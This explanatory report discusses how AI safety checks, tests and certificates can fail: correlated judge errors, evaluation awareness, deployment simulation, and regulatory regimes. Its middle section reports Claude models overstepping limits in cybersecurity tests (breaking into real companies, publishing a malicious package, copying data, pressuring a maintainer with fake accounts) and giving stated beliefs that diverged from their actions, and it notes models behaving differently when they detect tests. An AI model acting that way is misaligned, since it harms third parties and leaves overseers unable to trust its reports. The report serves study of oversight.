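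*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models prefer their own answers because those answers are better, using questions in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming whose answers could be checked. Much of the strong models' preference was justified, since they often did write the better answer. But when a strong model was wrong, which is the only case where a safety check is needed, it still tended to prefer its own answer.

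A judge from another company removes self-preference in the narrow sense, but it may still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors. Large and accurate models also shared many errors with each other, even when their developers and designs differed.

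Accurate models will agree often simply because both are right, so a fair measure has to subtract that. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they are unrelated, both are right on 64% of questions, and they pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so the expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, κ is about 0.42. The published measure also takes account of the probabilities that models give to each option.

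Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. They also found that more capable models made more similar errors. That trend is unwelcome because developers most want to use the most capable models as checkers. Both this study and Kim's rely heavily on multiple-choice questions, where one wrong option may be more tempting than the rest, so models could agree less on open-ended work.

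### How much a pass should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives the value of a check from two pass rates, one for safe systems and one for unsafe systems. Suppose that 10% of systems of some kind are unsafe, and that 95% of the safe ones pass a check. Then

P(unsafe | pass) = 0.1u / (0.1u + 0.9 × 0.95)

where u is the share of unsafe systems that pass. Out of 1,000 systems, 900 are safe and 855 of those pass. If u is 70%, then 70 of the 100 unsafe systems pass too, and the chance that a system which passed is unsafe is 70/925, or about 7.6%. That is hardly better than the 10% before the check. If u is 20%, the chance falls to 20/875, or about 2.3%. The 95% figure, which developers are more likely to notice because false alarms annoy people, has little influence on either result.

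Running the weak check again helps only if it can fail in new ways.

| Checks passed | Unsafe systems left (of 100) | Safe systems left (of 900) | Chance that a remaining system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weak check (u = 70%) | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |
| One strong check (u = 20%) | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Five weak checks with independent errors | 17 | 696 | 2.4% |
| One weak check run five times with the same errors | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |

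Five independent weak checks catch as many unsafe systems as one strong check, but they reject 204 safe systems instead of 45. If five runs of a check make identical errors, the last four add nothing.

Real checks lie in between. Suppose 60 of the 100 unsafe systems have a flaw that the check can't detect, and each of the other 40 has a 25% chance of passing on any run. The first run passes 70 unsafe systems, as before. If the safe systems get the same verdict each time, a second run lowers the chance that a system that passes is unsafe from 7.6% to 6.8%, but further runs can't bring it below 60/915, or about 6.6%. A robot that checks its speed against the flat-floor formula has this sort of flaw, because it will approve 2 m/s at the top of a wheelchair ramp every time it does the calculation.

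The same reasoning applies to two different models. If each misses a share m of unsafe systems, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss a share

m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two models each miss 20% of unsafe systems (m = 20%) and their errors are independent, both will miss the same system in 4% of cases. If their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, that rises to 12%, three times as many. Multiplying the two miss rates together assumes that ρ is zero, which is hard to defend given the evidence on shared errors.

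The hardest number to obtain is u, because developers have few systems they know to be unsafe. It can also change with conditions and may be higher if a model can tell it is being tested.

### Four break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The records are unusually informative about self-checking because two of the models wrote about whether their surroundings were real.

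The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to obtain a secret, the flag, from another machine. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but set no limits on where they could look for the flag. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments, and a misconfiguration left internet access open. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions, which is normal when measuring what a model can do. The safety of the tests therefore depended on the models having no internet access, and neither company was checking this while the tests ran.

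OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that some of its models had escaped from a test environment, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents found among 141,006 runs. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed some runs with internet access. These runs contained a fourth incident, from January.

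| Model | What it did | What its reasoning said about the target | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Entered the systems of a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's; in the run Anthropic studied most closely, it copied user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository; 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Simulated | The session ran out of time |
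| An internal research model | Lost contact with its target, looked for it elsewhere and broke into an unrelated organisation's system | Part of a sealed copy of the internet | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its own target unreachable by accident, tried to abandon the task, then entered an unrelated organisation's system and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise | The model used up its allowance of text |

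Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. In the fourth incident, the model recognised that the task had become impossible and issued the command to abandon it, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to abandon the task seven more times.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts after finding the fourth incident. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

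This is much better evidence than the first search, but four known cases are too few to estimate reliably how many incidents the scan would miss. A scan that missed half of all such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four. The second-stage reviewer was also a Claude model, so it may share blind spots with the models whose transcripts it read.

### The July explanation and the September revision

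In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as a simulation. The most recent of the three models stopped when it recognised a real company, which is consistent with more advanced models responding better, though Anthropic warned against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

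The main evidence for this explanation was the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out between actions. Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then concluded that this wasn't the real internet, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was in fact correct.

By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had added two alignment failures to the operational one. The models had engaged in motivated reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they had been reckless. The September assessment confirmed both failures. In it, Anthropic also withdrew the basis for the July explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs when the only support was what the models said they believed.

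That sentence matters well beyond these incidents. If a model writes "this is a simulation", the same process produces that statement and chooses the model's actions. Using the statement to explain those actions is rather like using the robot's wheel sensor to check whether the wheels have locked.

### What happened when researchers changed the evidence

Anthropic used resampling to avoid relying only on the models' own statements. Researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, edited the text before it, and had the model continue from there many times. If the model behaves as it does because it believes the target is simulated, evidence against that belief should change its behaviour.

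Considering that the internet might be real did little to change Mythos 5's behavior. Just before the model committed to publishing the package, researchers added signs that the internet was real. Its reasoning then raised that possibility in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment at much the same rate, roughly 45%. When told outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so.

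A reminder of the task's limits also worked, but not for long. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came right before its next action, and 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic suspects that this sort of momentum also affected how the model read new evidence.

Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during its task, one at a time and without the preceding text. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the task, the model had clearly described only 1% that way in its reasoning. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and hadn't addressed the question for the rest.

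Part of that gap has an innocent explanation. The researchers asked the copies directly whether the evidence was real, and the copies had not read a prompt stating that there was no internet access. A reasonable reader of that prompt would start out thinking a simulation was much more likely. If the odds were 1,000 to 1, ten independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would be enough to cancel them, and Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. The signs weren't independent, because one sufficiently elaborate replica of the internet could produce them all. But Mythos 5 should then have asked how likely it was that anyone had built such a replica for an exercise. Anthropic found no systematic attempt by the model to test its assumption after it got online.

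The internal research model wrote roughly 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) about whether it was on the real internet or inside a replica, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica. Its reasoning treated 31% of the evidence from this period as pointing to the real internet, while a fresh copy of the model treated 66% that way. In replays of the same period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. More deliberation didn't prevent the error, as one would expect if each step of reasoning repeats the bias of the last.

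Resampling also weakened the one encouraging finding from July, that this model had stopped after recognising a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about even odds of stopping within some 120 actions. If the same bias towards continuing affected every set of ten actions, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

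The model was much more willing to stop when it had permission. When researchers added an instruction allowing it to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its target. This precaution is easy to add, and a working version of it would presumably have helped the early Opus 4.6.

When asked at various points during the attack, Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the company's system. A record showing that the business was years old did not change the model's behaviour. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of continuations in which the model accessed the system from about 69% to 23%, mostly for reading, and a firmer note from the operator cut that share to zero. A monitor that checked only whether the model knew it was on the real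 internet would have missed the problem.

### Why asking the model is not enough

The models' answers to follow-up questions were hard to reconcile with each other or with the models' actions. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, almost none did, although it had seen far more evidence. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

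In 225 of 300 answers, the internal research model wrote that it would not proceed if it knew the target was real. In 210 of those 225 it proceeded anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. When asked who had authorised it to enter a real company's system, Opus 4.7 answered every time that nobody had. The right question was enough to elicit this information, much as the word "Wait" was enough to expose errors in Tsui's experiment, but nobody was there to ask it during the runs.

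Anthropic also examined the models with interpretability tools, which try to translate a network's internal activity into words. Of 234 actions where Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its environment was simulated, the tools described an internal signal as "real" in 44. This hints that the written reasoning was incomplete. But the tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive.

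All of these methods depend on language models, which graded most of the outputs, and there were too many for people to check them all. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as behaviour with and without a reminder, than in any single percentage. A grader that is too strict by the same amount in both conditions will still get the direction of the difference right. The researchers still say they trust written reasoning and follow-up answers most in practice, because they have the most experience interpreting them. That seems defensible for generating hypotheses, but for a safety guarantee, a stated belief should count as another output that needs testing.

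Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The claim is an assumption, and a model that finds it to be false still doesn't know whether it may use the internet. The instruction is part of the specification, so it still applies if the model finds that it has access.

### Tests of newer models

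Seven runs are too few to measure a tendency, so Anthropic built simulated exercises with the same features, including a task that could only be solved by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

The improvement is large, but the absolute rates are hard to interpret. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which pushes the rates up. The environments were also simulated, so a model that decided its target was fake was right. Both newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was fake. This isn't reassuring, because the original incidents happened when such statements proved unreliable. The low rates might also partly reflect models recognising that they are being tested, though Anthropic's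 results can't show whether they do.

Another simulated exercise copied parts of the OpenAI incident, and none of the eight released models attacked the outside target. To check that the exercise could detect a bad model, Anthropic also tested a model it had deliberately trained in flawed environments that rewarded cheating. That model attacked in 38% of runs. If runs are independent, ten runs would miss such a model less than 1% of the time, so repeating the test is worthwhile here. But Mythos 5 also scored zero, even though it had already broken into a real company's database. A test can be good at detecting one kind of unsafe model and miss another kind almost every time, so u in Bayes' rule has a different value for each.

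The tests Anthropic ran before releasing Mythos 5 had the same weakness. None of them included an exercise that mixed real and simulated signals and had no permitted solution. Anthropic had also trained two versions of the model, one with extra environments meant to teach it to respect limits and one without. It released the version without them because employees found it more usable and it did only slightly worse on the alignment tests, by no more than the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now thinks leaving the environments out was a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 worse.

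Anthropic did not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. One plausible contributor is that models do much of their training in simulations, where "this isn't real" is usually correct. A model that learned to assume this would also assume it in the real world, where it is usually wrong, which is an ordinary case of distribution shift.

In Anthropic's tests on the transcripts, new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

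### Evidence from outside Anthropic

All the figures on these four incidents come from the company that trained the models. Its agreement with METR provides for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. A separate METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relies solely on Anthropic's own report of August 2026. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, though it made no redactions. The review is therefore not an independent finding about the incidents.

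The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has investigated a different incident, from its own tests of Mythos 5 in July. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the intended limits in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reports, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

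AISI says alignment failures contributed to the incident. It also says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

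## One-time certification compared with continuing monitoring

An inspector who certifies a system relies largely on tests run before release. If the system never failed in those tests, the inspector can put an upper limit on its failure rate, but the limit falls slowly as tests accumulate and applies only to conditions like those in the tests.

### What failure-free testing can show

The calculation for the robot's 3,000 braking trials works for any failure rate p and any number n of independent trials. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, must be at most 5%, which requires

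n ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

If n trials produce no failures, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that the delivery robot fails in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, they need 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 46,000 for 99% confidence. If they want to allow for one failure, they need about 47,000 trials for 95% confidence.

A robot can meet the standard and still fail this test. A robot that fails once in 20,000 encounters, half the rate the standard allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. For a robot that fails at a tenth of the allowed rate, the chance is 74%.

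For the most critical systems, the required testing time is impractically long. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives one failure in a billion flight hours as an example of a requirement for aircraft flight control. Under the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets this requirement takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on each ten-hour flight. They calculated that a single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, but they note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

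Butler and Finelli also considered fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement as a possible shortcut. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testing is feasible for systems that handle inputs rarely, unlike flight controls, which process ten or more a second. A program that receives one input a day would need only about 16 months of testing if engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second.

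*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, uses the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring their actual fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

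Waymo's robotaxis have since driven almost the shorter distance, though only after release. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports 271 million miles without a driver. Those miles would support the 95% claim only if they included no fatalities, and only for the roads and software versions used. Testing claims about more common events takes much less driving. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about four million injury-free miles would be enough. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06.

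These figures hold only for the conditions of the trials. If 30 of the robot's 30,000 successful trials happened on wet floors, those 30 alone show only that the robot fails less than about 10% of the time on wet floors. In a rainy month, when one encounter in ten is on a wet floor, the tests can't rule out an overall failure rate of nearly 1%, about a hundred times the certified limit. The trials must also be independent, and thousands of stops in one corridor on one afternoon are closer to one test repeated thousands of times.

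### Tests that a model can recognise

Testers can try to match the conditions of use, but the system may be able to detect any remaining difference. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and to keep pollution within the limits only then. A language model may learn in training what tests look like, so it could behave differently during them without anyone programming it to. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

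Researchers usually measure how well a model can tell tests from real use by showing it transcripts of both and asking which are which. They report the result as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tried this on nine leading models with 1,000 transcripts. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

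*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models, 746 transcripts and questions chosen to suit each model. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families scored highest. The scores are confounded because the real conversations came from several different models. Every judge model found conversations written by Claude more like real use than those written by other models, so the scores may partly reflect recognition of a writing style rather than of tests.

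Asking a model directly whether it is being tested probably also overstates what it would notice unprompted. Searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested probably understates it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a new model made such remarks in safety tests and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in a test of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards), but the report adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports this caution. A simple classifier that read the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7.

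Models also mistake real use for a test. In experiments described in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told in the prompt that they were talking to real users still gave a probability of 15% to 55% that they were in a test. Text in the style of an AI researcher raised the probability further.

This could make the 3/n rule seriously misleading. Suppose a model fails once in every 1,000 real uses, recognises 99% of tests, and never fails a test it recognises. Of 30,000 tests, only 300 can then reveal the fault, and there is a 74% chance that none will. If none does, an inspector would conclude that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, when it is actually one in 1,000. The inspector has in effect run only 300 tests, which support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate.

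This is a worst case, because a model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. But there is evidence that recognising a test sometimes does change what a model does. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers strengthened or suppressed a model's internal signals of being tested, and its safety-relevant behaviour changed. A model may behave better because it detects a test, or worse because it concludes that nothing is real, as the Claude models did when they broke into real companies' systems.

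The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. It also describes a wider "evaluation gap", in which test results before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be afterwards. Models' ability to tell tests from real use is one cause of this gap, and ordinary distribution shift is another.

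### Testing on real conversations

One remedy is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this.

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new, unreleased model write the next reply.
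3. Have another model grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The rates are forecasts of what will happen after release.
4. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations and compare.

The method makes tests much harder to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.38% of real conversations, and the rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of that figure.

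The forecasts were useful but rough. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories that OpenAI's usual difficult prompts also cover, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on those prompts. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better than assuming every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates barely changed.

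The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which engineers can reduce. A 21-fold error would be unacceptable in a certificate that nobody revisits, though it is tolerable in a forecast that someone will soon check against real data.

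A simulation can easily miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. Agents are also hard to simulate because their next step depends on what their tools return. Giving an unreleased model live tools could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has a second model imitate the tools' responses. When the second model had access to the original records and code, a third model shown pairs of real and simulated runs did no better than chance at picking the real one.

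The UK's AI Security Institute uses its own staff's coding sessions for a similar comparison. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that a test can still be representative when the model suspects it is being tested. If the task itself causes the suspicion, the same task should cause it in real use too. Suspicion caused by the test environment is a problem because it will be absent after deployment.

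### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The aircraft had a valid certificate at the time of both crashes. Its software included a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were at too steep an angle to the airflow. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

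Boeing's safety analysis assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within about four seconds. A US congressional committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. US accident investigators found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the actual sensor fault, which sets off several cockpit warnings at once. The safety argument therefore depended on an assumption about pilots that Boeing had not tested under the conditions most likely to make it false.

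The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised Boeing employees to do many of the certification checks on its behalf. Regulators delegate because manufacturers have far more engineers who know the aircraft. But a manufacturer's check can repeat its own mistakes, and delegation depends on the regulator hearing about changes. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers later told government auditors that they had not known.

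Monitoring also failed. After the first crash, the FAA reminded pilots of the emergency procedure. In December 2018, it estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months after that estimate. The FAA had the information it needed, but it had not set a rule in advance for how much risk would ground the fleet.

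The redesigned software compares the aircraft's two sensors and switches MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, which makes it an assumption monitor with a fallback. The original aircraft was meant to warn pilots when the sensors disagreed, but the warning did not work on most of the fleet, and Boeing had known this since 2017.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported that the model had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it.

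In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals were already using. Across 38,455 stays at their own hospital, they measured an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

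The gap may have several causes. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis differently from Epic, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, and Epic's data came from other hospitals and earlier years. But a hospital that bought the model needed to know how well it would work on its own patients, and Epic's figure was a poor guide to that. The Michigan team could measure this because a hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, whereas the delivery robot rarely gets data on which floors were slippery. When labels eventually arrive, checking accuracy locally is fairly easy, and there is little excuse for waiting until the product is in wide use.

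### What makes a certificate lapse

From the start, the MAX's sensors and the Michigan hospital's patients did not match the original evidence. In other cases, the evidence is good at certification but later goes out of date.

New users are the most ordinary reason. If the robot moves from an office to a nursing home, it meets people who walk more slowly and may not step aside. A chatbot's users change even if it isn't deployed somewhere new. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events and the time of year as reasons why conversations after release may differ from the sample. For half of the kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than it typically differed between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI's adjustments to the model's instructions, but it suggests that a correct measurement can soon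 become inaccurate.

New tools change the harm that a model's mistakes can cause. If a language model writes a harmful command, nothing happens until someone connects the model to a program that runs commands. Conversations from before a tool existed can't show how a model will use it. Williams and colleagues therefore warn that their results do not show that the forecasts would stay accurate if a model's abilities to act suddenly expanded.

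If engineers change the robot's software after 30,000 successful trials, the new version has strictly completed none of the trials that the 3/n rule counts. But restarting the count after every small correction would discourage corrections, which would make the robot less safe. It is sensible to reuse old trials only where someone can show that the change doesn't affect them. A new colour for the robot's status light clearly doesn't, but a retrained vision network might affect every trial.

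Learning during use makes this a continuous problem. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the AI governance group Oxford AIGI, explains that the parameters of today's large models stay fixed between releases, so evaluators can test the same model that people use. In continual learning, the parameters change with each interaction. The article's hypothetical example is a coding assistant that learns from whether users accept its suggestions.

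Suppose the assistant refuses a request to exploit a security flaw, and the user replies that the work is an authorised test. Most people who say this are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from users' satisfaction, it will gradually refuse less often, even if nobody attacks it. If its rate of harmful answers starts at one in 10,000 and doubles every month, it will reach about one in 160 after six months. The original report would still be accurate about the model it tested, which would no longer be in use.

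Oxford AIGI suggests limits on how far a model may drift from its tested state, and automatic retesting when a model exceeds them. It also suggests logging what the model learns and using separate parts for safety and new learning. A drift limit is hard to choose because a small change in parameters can cause a large change in behaviour. Scrivens proved a safe limit for a tiny simulated controller, but no comparable proof exists for a large language model. Constant retesting is also risky because a model that learns from every interaction may learn to pass the tests. As of January 2026, the leading models did not use continual learning on a large scale, and Oxford AIGI thought this might still be some way off.

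### Legal duties before and after release

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines certification with monitoring for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Before release, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. For most of the uses the Act lists, providers do the assessment themselves. Some biometric systems and many regulated products need an outside body to assess them, and its certificates last at most four or five years, depending on the type of system.

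A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, and is defined as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A system may therefore keep learning after release without a new assessment if the provider specified the changes beforehand and the original assessment covered them.

The definition concerns changes to the system. If the cleaners switch to a slippery polish, nobody has modified the robot, so its assessment stays valid even though its braking assumption is now false. Post-market monitoring is meant to detect such problems by requiring providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, but within ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption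 of critical infrastructure.

The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already had their own safety laws. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including testing their models and reporting serious incidents.

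The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles medical device updates through a "predetermined change control plan", which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, describing the intended changes, how it will make and test each one, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might allow a company to retrain its tumour-detection program on scans from new hospitals, provided that the program still finds at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed test set.

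This is a good compromise for foreseeable changes, because the regulator approves the test before anyone knows the result. The approach depends heavily on the test set. If the fixed set contains no scans from a new type of scanner, a retrained program can pass while doing badly on that scanner.

A third approach is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore platforms have long had to write safety cases. A safety case can be as static as a certificate, but it lists the assumptions behind each claim, so people can revise it when an assumption fails.

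| Event | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | FDA change plan | Safety case updated during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | Conformity assessment, often by the provider | The FDA reviews the device and the plan together | The developer argues for safety and an assessor reviews the argument |
| Planned update | No new assessment | No new application | The developer adds the new test results |
| Unplanned update | New assessment if the change is substantial | New application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The developer revises every claim that the change affects |
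| Changed surroundings, same system | Left to monitoring and incident reports | Left to monitoring and incident reports | The developer reopens any claim whose assumption has failed |

In the wet floor example, only the updated safety case (last row) connects the floor's condition directly to the claim that the robot is safe. This works only if somebody listed that condition among the assumptions and keeps measuring it.

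### Updating a safety case with data from use

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) show how the numbers in a safety case can change as evidence arrives. They divide the conditions of use into situations, such as rain by day or dry weather at night, and keep a separate record of successes and failures for each. The data can come from "shadow mode", in which engineers run the component and record its outputs without letting them control anything.

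For r successes and s failures in one situation, the uncertainty is

u = W / (r + s + W)

where W sets the weight of the starting assumption and is usually 2 when there are two possible outcomes. The estimated failure rate is s/(r + s + W) plus u times the rate that one would assume without data. Take the 30,000 successful braking trials again, of which 30 were on wet floors, and assume a starting failure rate of one half.

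| Situation | Successes | Failures | Uncertainty | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 29,970 | 0 | 0.007% | 0.003% |
| Wet floor | 30 | 0 | 6.3% | 3.1% |

The overall estimate is about 0.006% when one encounter in a thousand is on a wet floor, as in the trials. In a month when one in ten is on a wet floor, the estimate rises to about 0.32%, roughly fifty times higher, even if the robot has not yet hit anything. A single record that pools all encounters would still give about 0.003%.

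The 3.1% comes entirely from the starting assumption, since the robot has never failed on a wet floor. Engineers can use it to decide where to test next, but not as a measurement. Herd and colleagues tested the method on a network that detects people and vehicles in road scenes, and found weaknesses in particular situations that a single overall rate had hidden. When it is uncertain which situation the component is in, the method divides each result among the possible situations in proportion to their probability.

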